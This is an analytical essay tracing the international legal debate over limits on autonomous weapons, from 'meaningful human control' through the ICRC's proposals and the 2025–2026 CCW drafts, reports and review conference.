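By 2014 meaningful human control had become a major theme of the UN talks, though delegates did not all mean the same thing by it. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks" from the phrase. That left at least three possible meanings, which were control over weapon systems, over their critical functions, or over attacks. Under the first reading, a government might claim to control a weapon system because it had tested it thoroughly before sending it to the front, whereas control over attacks requires someone to judge each one.

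Horowitz and Scharre feared that "meaningful human control" would become an "empty platitude" that appeared to settle the argument but only moved it to the question of what "meaningful" meant. The problem is more serious if the phrase defines what a treaty bans. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) describes fully autonomous weapons as weapons that would select and engage targets without such control. If a treaty used that definition, a state could escape the ban by asserting that its control was meaningful, and other states would have no agreed standard for disputing the claim.

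Horowitz and Scharre distinguish between people who see meaningful human control as a guide to complying with existing law and people who want it as a separate rule. For the first group, the law of war still sets the minimum, however loosely anyone reads "meaningful". The second group would prohibit a weapon that failed the new test even if it could satisfy every existing rule, so they have more need for the test to be precise.

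The United States preferred the wording of its 2012 directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful", and Article 36 has itself listed it as an acceptable alternative. The bigger difference is between judgement and control. A commander can exercise judgement before launching a weapon and then have no influence over it, so the American wording accommodates long unsupervised operations more easily. It also allows the level of human involvement to vary with the weapon and the situation.

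Roff and Moyes defend the phrase "meaningful human control" because it is open. They say "meaningful" mainly means that states still have to work out what kind of control they require, and that many governments and campaigners could agree on the need for control before agreeing on its details. They expect the final boundaries to be a political choice. Existing law is also imprecise. The proportionality rule binds states even though, as Article 36 observed in 2013, nobody can say exactly where civilian harm becomes excessive under it.

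The comparison with proportionality has limits, because commanders and lawyers have applied that rule to real attacks for decades and at least share an idea of what they are weighing. In 2016 states had not yet agreed whether humans were to control a weapon, a function or an attack. An open phrase can help start a negotiation under such conditions, but a commander cannot use it to determine how long a weapon may run.

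### The guiding principles of 2019

The CCW's expert group affirmed ten guiding principles in 2018 and added another in 2019. The convention's member states endorsed all eleven that November, though the principles are not legally binding. They confirm that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. States should operate these weapons within a responsible chain of human command, review whether new weapons are lawful, and assess the risks, including hacking and acquisition by terrorists. Other principles protect peaceful uses of the technology and discourage policymakers from describing weapons as if they were people.

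This gives some support to the idea that open wording helps states agree, because governments that disagreed about a treaty still accepted human responsibility as common ground. But the agreed text does not contain the phrase "meaningful human control". The principle added in 2019 refers instead to "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that the weapon's use complies with international law. How much interaction is necessary depends on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities.

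The principles do not define an autonomous weapon or set a minimum level of human involvement. They omit Article 36's proposed requirement that a human judge each attack, and they do not specify the level of command at which judgement must be exercised. They set no limit on duration, area or the number of engagements. One government might activate a weapon for ten minutes over empty sea and another for a month over a province, and both could claim to follow the principles as long as they maintained that their use was lawful.

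## 2020 to 2026: the Red Cross position and the reasoning behind it

The guiding principles of 2019 left open how much human involvement an autonomous weapon needs. The ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) had put this question to experts at a two-day workshop in Stockholm that June. The experts worked through fictional but realistic uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air, and asked what a user could do in each to keep the weapon's effects predictable. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) sets out the results, and the ICRC based its own proposals partly on them.

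### Three ways to control a weapon

Boulanin and colleagues sort the available measures into three groups:

- Controls on the weapon's use restrict its targets, how long it operates, the area it covers and the effects it can have. They include fail-safe mechanisms, which stop or destroy a weapon that strays outside its limits.
- Controls on the environment keep civilians away, for example with fences, warnings or an exclusion zone for ships and aircraft.
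- Controls through human–machine interaction let a person watch the weapon, intervene and switch it off.

The workshop found no combination that suited every case. But in most foreseeable circumstances a user would need measures from all three groups, and where one was weak the others would have to be stricter. For example, if an enemy jams the radio link, all supervision ends, but a timer and a boundary programmed into the weapon still work.

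Supervision can also fail without an enemy's help, as the Patriot shootings of 2003 showed, and it takes a lot of people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of humans a team of robots needs:

humans = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

By this formula, four drones with one weapon each would need nine people. But autonomous weapons appeal to armies partly because they can field more of them with fewer staff, so commanders will be tempted to cut the number of supervisors.

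Like Roff and Moyes, Boulanin and colleagues expect a weapon's effects to be harder to predict over longer periods and larger areas, though much depends on the weapon and its surroundings. They therefore think a weapon that operates for a long time needs a narrower target profile, a smaller area and stronger fail-safe mechanisms than one that operates briefly.

The experts disagreed about whether better technology would eventually make such limits unnecessary. Some held that a more sophisticated weapon needs less control by its user during an attack, while others held that the law requires people to make judgements however good the machine is. Both sides accepted the three groups of controls as a minimum, so they disagreed mainly about whether armies could relax them later.

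### The position of May 2021

The ICRC had been calling for international limits since 2015 without saying whether they should be law, policy or shared practice. On 12 May 2021 it came down in favour of new binding law. The ICRC (2021) asked states for two prohibitions:

- Unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
- Autonomous weapons that target people.

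For all other autonomous weapons, it asked for a combination of four kinds of restriction:

- Limits on the types of target, for example to objects that are military by nature.
- Limits on the "duration, geographical scope and scale of use".
- Limits on the situations of use, for example to places without civilians or civilian objects.
- Requirements for human–machine interaction, so that people can supervise the weapon effectively, intervene in time and deactivate it.

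Limits on duration, area and scale therefore apply only to weapons that neither prohibition covers. Under the ICRC's proposal, a weapon that targets people would be unacceptable however short its timer. The Mine Ban Treaty likewise bans anti-personnel mines regardless of any timer.

The case for banning weapons that target people is partly legal and partly ethical. Legally, a soldier may become protected within seconds by surrendering or being wounded, and no sensor pattern reliably captures either. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since according to the ICRC some states read it as surrender and others as an offer to talk. The ethical objection would remain even if the sensors never made a mistake. The ICRC objects to reducing a human life to sensor data, and argues that removing the human decision also removes the possibility of mercy where the law would have allowed killing.

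The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons covers unpredictability that comes from the machine itself as well as from its surroundings. The ICRC's main example is software that keeps learning after activation, so what triggers a strike may change while the weapon is in the air. A duration limit would leave less time for such changes, but the user would still not know what the weapon might attack.

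The ICRC gives three reasons for limiting time, area and the number of strikes. The limits help users know the situation well enough to anticipate the effects of an attack. They also reduce the risk that circumstances change during the attack, and they make supervision easier. The ICRC presents the limits as an extension of what armed forces already do, since most autonomous weapons run in autonomous mode only for short periods and many stay fixed in place.

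Existing practice shows that armies can work within such limits, at least for the weapons they have used most. A gun that defends a ship needs to fire on its own only while missiles are approaching, so a short time limit barely reduces its usefulness. A loitering munition is useful because it can search for hours, so a short limit would remove much of its value. Practice in missile defence is therefore weak evidence that armies would accept similar limits on loitering munitions.

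### The legal argument, step by step

The ICRC's 2021 paper said what states should do and gave the reasons briefly. The ICRC set out the legal reasoning in detail in October 2025. The part that leads to limits on duration, area and scale runs roughly as follows:

1. The user does not choose what the weapon strikes, when or where.
2. The law of war requires people to judge whether each attack is lawful in its particular circumstances. They cannot pass this duty to a machine.
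3. After activation nobody makes that judgement, so people must make it beforehand. An attack therefore begins at activation.
4. At activation, the user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful. This covers the whole area and the whole period, whatever triggers the strike, and it includes changes that the user could reasonably foresee.
5. Changes that would overturn the judgement become more likely as area and duration grow and as the scene becomes more dynamic.
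6. A person can make such a judgement only if the number of possible outcomes is small. The user therefore needs strict limits on the weapon and on where and how it operates.

Step 4 is demanding. If a commander activates a weapon against enemy troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to set it off, the ICRC regards this as an indiscriminate attack, which the law forbids. It takes the same view if the commander activates the weapon without knowing what else might trigger it. Users must therefore understand what the sensors measure, how darkness or weather affects them, and how the weapon would react to enemy decoys.

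Duration would matter even with perfect sensors, because the rule of proportionality weighs expected civilian harm against anticipated military advantage, and both can change while the weapon is active. For example, an air force might send a munition to destroy a radar before a bombing raid. At six in the morning, the strike might save several aircrews. If commanders cancel the raid at eight, destroying the same radar at noon may gain them very little, and the harm to people living beside it may have become excessive, even though the munition would still identify the radar correctly.

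Some governments, including those of Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, emphasise that military advantage should be judged from an attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. A user could try to exploit this by treating a week of unrelated strikes as one attack, much as Roff and Moyes feared. The ICRC accepts that a user may consider strikes together if they serve a common objective, such as destroying several radars to disable one air-defence system. But the attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits, and an unrelated strike needs its own justification.

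Taking precautions may mean not using an autonomous weapon at all. The ICRC thinks the law may require an attacker to choose another available weapon if it would let a person intervene before the strike and so reduce civilian harm. The speed of an autonomous weapon does not excuse the attacker from taking a precaution that a slower weapon would have made possible.

The ICRC does not seem to intend step 4 literally. That would rule out almost any autonomous weapon, because any sensor can make errors and "every strike it might make" includes strikes made in error. In 2021 the ICRC wrote that limits should let users be "reasonably certain" that an attack will comply with the law, and in 2025 it again asked for a reasonable degree of certainty about a weapon's effects. It has not said how certain is reasonable, which anyone turning the argument into limits in hours and square kilometres would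 have to decide.

### When an attack begins

Step 3 is the most disputed part of the argument. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", but does not specify when an attack starts. Under a rival interpretation, the attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a person or object as a target.

The rival view has some merit. A munition that circles for two hours, finds nothing and lands has done no violence to anyone, and it seems odd to call its flight an attack. A judgement made at detection could also be based on more recent information than one made at launch.

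Boulanin and colleagues reject it because activation already endangers anyone in the area who fits the target profile, even before the sensors find them. They take this reasoning from a 1982 survey by an international society of military lawyers, whose members generally felt that an attack occurs whenever a mine directly endangers someone. They also record the objection that an act can be an attack even if its consequences never materialise. The ICRC cites as a further precedent the 1996 protocol on landmines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment soldiers put a mine in place.

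Boulanin and colleagues hold that the munition that lands without firing has still taken part in an attack, because it endangered people. The ICRC counts each engagement as a separate attack, so a munition that fires three times has made three attacks, all beginning at the same moment. This slight difference matters little in practice, because the user has to assess all the possible strikes in advance either way.

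The rival view, that an attack begins when the weapon detects a target, could loosen or tighten the limits considerably. A government might infer that the person who launched the weapon has a lighter duty and may therefore leave it operating for longer. But since the law places the duty on people, one could equally infer that a person must be present to judge each target as the weapon finds it, which would end unsupervised use. Even on the rival view, a user has duties before the attack begins, because the law requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians throughout their military operations.

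An advantage of the ICRC's interpretation is that a specific person must always make the judgment while they can still act on it. But the interpretation rests partly on the assumption that the law must work this way. A state that thinks software could one day perform the assessment would not accept step 2, and so would have less reason to accept step 3.

### Objects that are military by nature

How long a judgement stays valid depends heavily on what the weapon attacks. An object can be a lawful target because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A warship is military by nature. A hill may be a target because of its location, a bridge because enemy forces are about to cross it, and a hotel because troops are sleeping there. In each case the object must contribute effectively to the enemy's military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage at the time.

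A hotel used by troops stops being a target when they leave. The ICRC therefore wants autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships, because their status is much less likely to change between activation and strike. Sensors can also recognise them more easily. A weapon that identifies a type of enemy submarine by its sound is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one designed to detect utility trucks used by soldiers may well strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

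This restriction makes longer operations easier to justify. A judgement that a submarine is a military target may hold for weeks, while one about a requisitioned bus may expire when the passengers get off. But a tank will still look like a tank if it drives into a crowded street or its crew tries to surrender. The ICRC also asks for limits on duration, area and situation because restricting targets by their nature doesn't account for who is near them.

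### A worked example

A simple model shows how these limits interact. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose a weapon searches an area for military trucks and strikes anything that matches its target profile. Civilian vehicles pass through, and occasionally the weapon mistakes one for a target. On average:

expected wrongful strikes = area × hours × non-target vehicles per km² per hour × chance of a false match

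If a weapon operates over 100 km² for six hours, with 0.5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour and a 1% chance of a false match for each, it will encounter 300 civilian vehicles (100 × 6 × 0.5) and can be expected to strike three of them. If the user confines it to 4 km² for half an hour, it will encounter one vehicle, and the expected number of wrongful strikes falls to 0.01.

| Area | Duration | Civilian vehicles encountered | Expected wrongful strikes | Chance of at least one |
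|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km² | 6 hours | 300 | 3 | about 95% |
| 100 km² | 30 minutes | 25 | 0.25 | about 22% |
| 4 km² | 6 hours | 12 | 0.12 | about 11% |
| 4 km² | 30 minutes | 1 | 0.01 | about 1% |

The last column assumes that false matches are independent of each other. A commander who knew these figures could not claim to be reasonably certain that the operation in the first row would be lawful, because wrongful strikes are almost bound to happen. The last row is open to argument, since one might accept 99% as reasonable certainty or refuse a 1% risk of killing a family in a car when a remotely controlled weapon could do the same job.

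A scale limit instead caps the number of strikes. If the user of the first operation allows the weapon only two engagements, at most two strikes can be wrongful. If no real target uses up an engagement, the expected number of wrongful strikes falls from 3 to about 1.75, but the chance of at least one is still about 95%. The cap does not make the first strike lawful, because the user could foresee at activation that it would probably hit a civilian.

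The cap is far more useful against a fault that repeats. Suppose the weapon normally never mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target, but has a 1% chance of a fault that makes it attack every vehicle it meets. Without a cap, the average is again three wrongful strikes (1% of 300). A cap of two engagements cuts that to 0.02, because a faulty weapon has to stop after two strikes. A scale limit therefore protects well against a rare, catastrophic failure but poorly against a low, steady rate of mistakes.

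The model treats traffic as constant, but a road that is empty at dawn may be full when a market opens, and a user who has watched it for an hour knows less about it as the day goes on. Long operations are therefore worse than the formula predicts. The model also leaves out proportionality, since it counts only mistaken targets and not the people near a correctly identified one.

If engineers reduced the chance of a false match from 1% to 0.01%, the largest operation in the table would produce 0.03 wrongful strikes on average instead of 3. Someone who thinks the limits exist only to compensate for poor sensors would then relax them. The ICRC would reply that the user still could not judge six hours ahead what military advantage a strike would bring, as in the case of the radar and the cancelled raid.

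Supporters of autonomous weapons also argue that machines may comply with the law better than frightened or tired soldiers. The ICRC replies that people use autonomous weapons too, so the comparison should be whether a person attacks more lawfully with a weapon aimed at a chosen target or with one that finds its own. It adds that under limits on autonomous weapons, armies could still put the same precise sensors on weapons that people aim. This is a good answer where a person could have aimed the weapon, but a weaker one where jamming has cut the link to the operator or missiles arrive too fast for a person to respond. The ICRC also supports its claim that autonomy makes compliance harder with reasoning rather than casualty data.

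### Why the ICRC gives no numbers

The ICRC has never said how many hours, square kilometres or engagements are too many. This seems a serious weakness, because if a treaty only required states to limit duration, a state could set the limit at six months and other governments would have trouble showing that it had broken the rule.

The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, from March 2024, contains draft treaty provisions under which states would take measures to protect civilians. These include limits on where, when and in what situations a weapon operates and on the number of engagements it can undertake. The draft has the same gap, because it leaves the size of each limit to the user.

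However, a single number would fit the ICRC's own argument badly. In the model, keep the area at 4 km² and the chance of a false match at 1%, and ask how long the weapon may run before the expected number of wrongful strikes reaches 0.01:

| Invented setting | Civilian vehicles or vessels per km² per hour | Time until 0.01 expected wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|
| City | 50 | 18 seconds |
| Countryside | 0.5 | 30 minutes |
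| Remote sea | 0.0005 | 500 hours, about three weeks |

A universal limit of one hour would be 200 times too long in the city and would serve no purpose at sea. The permissible duration depends on how long the user's judgement remains valid, so it has to vary with the place, the target and the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2020, warning that specifying the criteria for human control in technical detail might be difficult and perhaps "counterproductive".

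Earlier treaties set numerical limits, such as one hour for drifting mines and fewer than ten submunitions in a shell. Each limit applied to one kind of device whose failures governments already understood. States could set similar limits for, for example, loitering munitions that attack radars, even though no single figure would suit all autonomous weapons.

A rule could also require commanders to set a duration, an area and a maximum number of engagements before each activation, and to record their reasons. Investigators could then compare the weapon's behaviour with the recorded limits and assess whether those limits were reasonable. The ICRC's argument supports this, because a user who has judged every possible strike over a whole period must already have a period in mind. Its reasoning also explains why its proposals give no universal figure, but their lack of a procedure for setting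 a figure in each case is a gap.

### When nobody can intervene

Some weapons leave a person no time or opportunity to stop them. The ICRC thinks the law requires control over a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not over the weapon itself at every moment. A user can exercise some control over those effects in advance.

Under the 2024 draft, states must ensure, as far as feasible, that a person can supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off. A weapon that does not allow this must be able to destroy or neutralise itself, and must have a backup that deactivates it, for example by irreversibly exhausting a battery. The backup must ensure that the weapon stops working as an autonomous weapon "when it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was launched". The ICRC took its definitions of these mechanisms from the treaty on cluster munitions.

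That last condition again sets no number, and it is difficult to engineer. A battery runs down after a certain time, whether or not the military purpose still exists. In the case of the cancelled raid, the purpose ended at eight o'clock, and a timer set at six could not have accounted for that. Designers can only choose a duration that is short compared with the time it takes plans to change.

As with mines, self-destruction therefore replaces only part of what a supervisor does. It eventually ends the danger, but a supervisor can also call off a strike if a school bus appears.

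The ICRC's wording on civilians has also varied. The draft provisions of 2024 would limit place, time and situation "including to avoid concentrations of civilians". The legal paper of 2025 recommends using the weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The difference is considerable on land, where a valley with three farms contains civilians but hardly a concentration of them. If states adopted the stricter wording, duration and area limits would mainly serve to keep the area free of civilians, while under the looser wording they would also have to protect civilians living there, such as the farmers.

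### What the ICRC asked for in August 2026

By the summer of 2026 the CCW's expert group had a draft report containing elements of a possible agreement. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorsed these elements as a sufficient basis for negotiating a binding treaty in 2027, and identified the parts that states should not weaken:

- The definition of the weapons, in paragraph 25.
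- The prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 34, especially on using a weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.
- The requirement of human judgement and control in paragraph 36, including the practical measures that explain how to carry it out.
- The requirements in paragraphs 38 and 39 covering a weapon's whole life, such as tests in realistic and varied conditions and adequately predictable selection of targets.

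The ICRC also proposed two additions. The first would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The second would restrict all autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. Earlier versions of the draft, including that of December 2025, had contained this restriction, and the ICRC wanted it restored.

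Some of the ICRC's reasons for the ban on targeting people had little to do with the battlefield. Police forces might acquire such weapons, although human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might acquire them too. A limit on duration or area in the law of war would not reduce these risks, since the people most likely to misuse the weapons would not observe it.

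Neither addition concerned duration, area or scale, but both affect how strict those limits need to be. If a treaty allowed autonomous weapons to attack only warships, radars and tanks, a user's judgement about the target could remain sound for some time. If it also allowed attacks on requisitioned buses, that judgement might hold only until the bus next stopped, and commanders would have to keep operations much shorter to meet the same legal standard.

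## 2012 to 2026: what states wrote into directives and draft agreements

The United States has resisted a treaty on autonomous weapons, but since 2012 it has limited how long its own may engage targets. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or get further input from an operator before it continues. The 2023 revision added a similar limit on geographical area.

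Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to search a ten-kilometre square for enemy radars until 2 p.m. If the munition finds a radar at 2:05, or just outside the square, it needs an operator's approval to attack. The directive has no separate cap on the number of engagements, though a commander could impose one as an operational constraint.

The directive sets no maximum duration or area either. A commander may intend a month-long search of a whole province if the operation is lawful and the weapon has passed the Pentagon's reviews. The rule therefore guards against a weapon that operates longer than ordered, but does little about orders that are too broad. A treaty limit, such as the one hour allowed for drifting mines in 1907, guards against both because it applies whatever the captain intends. A treaty is also harder to undo, since the Pentagon can rewrite a directive on its own,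 just as successive administrations have rewritten American landmine policy.

A commander can fit the limit to the circumstances, which a single figure in a treaty cannot do. The drafts that states discussed under the CCW would have combined the two approaches by requiring every state to limit time, area and scale while leaving the size of each limit to the user.

### The draft of December 2025

In its 2023 report, the CCW's expert group agreed that states should, "when necessary", limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. Each state could decide when such limits were necessary. Later that year the convention's members told the group to draw up elements of an instrument by 2026 "without prejudging its nature", so the elements might become part of a treaty or a political declaration, or not be used at all.

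Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, collected the emerging agreement in a "rolling text" that he kept revising. He later told delegates that the group had met formally for 30 days over three years, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains all three limits. (The initials stand for the expert group and for "lethal autonomous weapons systems".) Under paragraph 7 of its third section, states "should ensure" human judgement and control through measures that include the following:

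- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting target types, duration, geographical scope and "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously".
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example through machine learning during the mission.
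- People can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- The weapon operates only within "a defined perimeter" and only against military objects.

The ban on self-modification protects the other limits. If a munition could extend its search from one hour to three because it had found nothing, the one-hour limit a human had chosen would no longer constrain it.

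The words "and/or" weaken the measure, because a state could comply by fitting a remote off-switch and no timer. If the enemy then jammed the radio link, nobody could use the switch and nothing else would stop the weapon. The ICRC's 2024 draft had closed this gap by requiring self-destruction or self-neutralisation wherever a person could not intervene.

The text uses "should" for everything in paragraph 7, but its language is firmer elsewhere. Using an autonomous weapon "is prohibited" if the user cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law of war requires, and human judgement and control "is needed". Paragraph 8 adds that the prohibitions, requirements and measures "must be taken into account" when states design, develop and use the weapons, but a government could take a duration limit into account and still decide against having one.

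The text was not final, and it opens with the understanding that no part of it has consensus until all of it does. Even so, Brazil announced in September 2025 that 42 countries considered an earlier version a sufficient basis for negotiations, and by September 2026 more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). When the talks resumed in March 2026, Le Poidevin (2026), reporting for Reuters, described the text under discussion as non-binding.

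### What the expert group adopted in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after a week in which states removed much of the December wording. The July draft had already left out other parts of it. The ICRC noted in August that the draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature.

By the time delegates debated the limits in the final week, the chair's proposed wording no longer included the number of engagements either. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked the chair to put it back, according to an automatic transcript of the debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The ICRC's delegate argued that the number gave useful, concrete guidance on what "scale" meant and did not merely repeat the word.

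There is a good case for this view, because "scale" alone could mean the number of weapons, their firepower or the size of the operation, whereas an investigator can count engagements. A cap on engagements is also the best limit for containing a fault that makes a weapon attack one wrong target after another.

The wording on time and area had softened too, and now described limits that a user "can" set. The delegate of Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options. The ICRC's delegate also read the word as requiring only that a user be able to set limits. That requirement is close to the American directive, under which the weapon must be able to keep within a limit and the commander sets the limit.

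On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. According to another United Nations transcript, he told delegates that the paragraph on measures was essentially in line with the 2023 report, with clarifications to make it usable. The 2023 wording includes duration and geographical scope, so the revised draft almost certainly still included both.

They probably survived into the adopted report, but this is less certain because states kept cutting text after 3 September. The chair's draft of that morning still required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and he had explained the terms in it to reassure doubters. The adopted report contains none of these four requirements, according to the South Korean weekly 한겨레21 (Hankyoreh 21). When the chair presented the report to another meeting a week later, he mentioned "relevant measures" for exercising control without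 listing them.

The weekly's comparison of the June draft with the final report, 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), found that several other safeguards had disappeared. Four parts of the December paragraph set or protect the limits, and they fared as follows:

| Measure in December 2025 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Limits on duration and geographical scope | In the drafts of the final week, as limits a user "can" set; probably in the adopted report |
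| Limit on the number of engagements | Dropped |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a human | Dropped |
| Restriction to military objects, within a defined perimeter | Restriction to military objects gone by July 2026 |

The adopted report also lacks the prohibition on using weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit. This omission may matter more than any single measure, because the ICRC bases limits on time and area on the user's need to foresee what the weapon might do. Without the prohibition, those limits look like good practice with no stated purpose, and a state has less reason to make them strict.

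The chair also deleted a paragraph from the December text under which states were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but he thought "should" would be worse because it might weaken duties that states already had. He left the matter to future negotiations.

States also argued at length about word order. The June draft called for "human judgement and control", while the chair's later version had "control and human judgement". Supporters of the older phrase feared that the new one would let a machine do the controlling. The British delegate preferred the new phrase because human mechanisms are only one of the kinds of control that may be needed. The distinction matters less than it seems to for a duration limit, because even when a timer stops the weapon,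 a person has to decide when it will do so. Machine control becomes a problem if software also chooses the duration.

In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening provisions that had wide support. Besides the four terms above, the final version of the talks' report lost references to design and development and to ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch still considered the report a sufficient foundation for a treaty. Austria's delegate regretted last-minute changes by "a few delegations" but called the common ground "no minor feat".

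### What counts as one system

The report gave states an agreed description of autonomous weapons, which the 2019 guiding principles lacked. The description covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target with lethal results, without intervention by a human operator.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari doubts that this settles much. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which limited the description to parts a weapon needs to work. A missile battery can fire without data from a military weather station, so the station would not have counted as part of the weapon. Parts that only have to "operate together" form a looser group. In a network of sensors, software and launchers, one node may spot a target, another confirm it and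 a third fire, and the next attack may use different nodes. Sari concludes that it may not be possible to determine in advance which combination makes up the autonomous weapon.

This creates a problem for limits that apply to each system. Suppose a rule allowed each autonomous weapon two engagements within a five-kilometre circle. If twelve launchers share the sensors of a whole front, an army could count them as one system or twelve, and claim two engagements or twenty-four. It could also draw the circle around a launcher, a sensor or the target. The cap on submunitions in the cluster munitions treaty avoids this problem because each shell is a separate object that is easy to count. For a network, states would have to attach the limits to something else, such as a commander's order.

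### The case against binding limits

Russia's delegate made the broadest objection a week after the report's adoption. He said that international law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that Russia saw no convincing argument for adding restrictions. He called human control an important part of complying with the law, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control.

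The United States has also moved further from international rules on military AI generally. It voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2024, but in 2025 it joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in voting against a similar one. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States said the resolution risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

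The claim that existing law is enough has some support in the texts. Existing law already forbids attacks on civilians, disproportionate attacks and weapons that cannot distinguish their targets. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a research paper for the German parliament (Deutscher Bundestag), finds that autonomous weapons do not in themselves break international law. Even the 2025 UN General Assembly resolution sponsored by treaty supporters recognises that new technologies could help to protect civilians in certain circumstances.

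But the September debate suggests that states disagree about what existing law requires. 한겨레21 reports that they argued over the clause prohibiting weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit. The American delegation called the clause redundant because another clause already required lawful use. The Israeli delegation thought it went further than the law. In its view, the law requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not require the user to foresee a weapon's effects before using it. Austria replied that the clause fully reflected existing duties and that no delegation had objected to it for years.

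The American and Israeli objections cannot both be right, because a clause cannot repeat existing law and also go beyond it. If allies with experienced military lawyers read the same clause so differently, there is a practical reason to write the rule down.

Several delegations objected on grounds of feasibility. Singapore's delegate disagreed with a proposal that humans keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". An air-defence weapon may face threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully. Israel's delegate also wanted to avoid any suggestion of continuous supervision, and said people could exercise judgement through design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate.

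These are good arguments against making supervision compulsory everywhere, but not against the three limits. A crew can decide before a missile appears that the ship's guns will fire automatically for the next fifteen minutes, within a certain arc, at up to a set number of targets. Nobody has to react within seconds for those limits to work. The less a person can do during an attack, the more depends on the parameters people set beforehand, which Israel's own list of tools includes.

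Canada's delegate wanted the measures to depend on context and did not think a state should have to apply all of them every time. A weapon waiting deep underwater for enemy submarines, in waters that no civilian vessel enters, might lawfully stay active for weeks.

Earlier in the same debate, the ICRC's delegate had pointed out that the measures set no thresholds for area or duration and that their details would vary from case to case. The submarine weapon could therefore have a three-week limit. Canada and the ICRC agree that circumstances should determine the size of a limit, but disagree about whether a user must always set one.

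The ICRC has the better argument on that narrower point. A user who cannot name any period after which the weapon should stop has probably not thought about how the situation might change. Naming one takes little effort, and American commanders already work under a directive that presupposes they have a time and area in mind. The strongest reason for refusing is probably legal exposure, because once a treaty requires a limit, other governments can ask what it was and whether it was reasonable.

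Delegations had a similar exchange about predictability. Türkiye's delegation objected that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan's answered that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, but that a weapon still had to be predictable. Neither offered a figure for how predictable it should be, and the requirement was dropped from the report.

### The review conference of November 2026

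Support for a treaty was growing ahead of the CCW's review conference, planned for 16 to 20 November. According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiations by early September, including 70 of the convention's 128 voting members. Support in the General Assembly was broader. In 2025, 156 states backed a resolution urging work "with a view to future negotiation", according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025). In October 2026, 163 countries voted for a further resolution, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), published in a newsletter that favours a treaty.

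Supporters disagreed mainly about how fast to move. Seven countries from different regions wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

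Decisions required consensus, so these numbers were not enough to pass one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the central phrase was weakened in closed negotiations. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday they discussed a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define, and later "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

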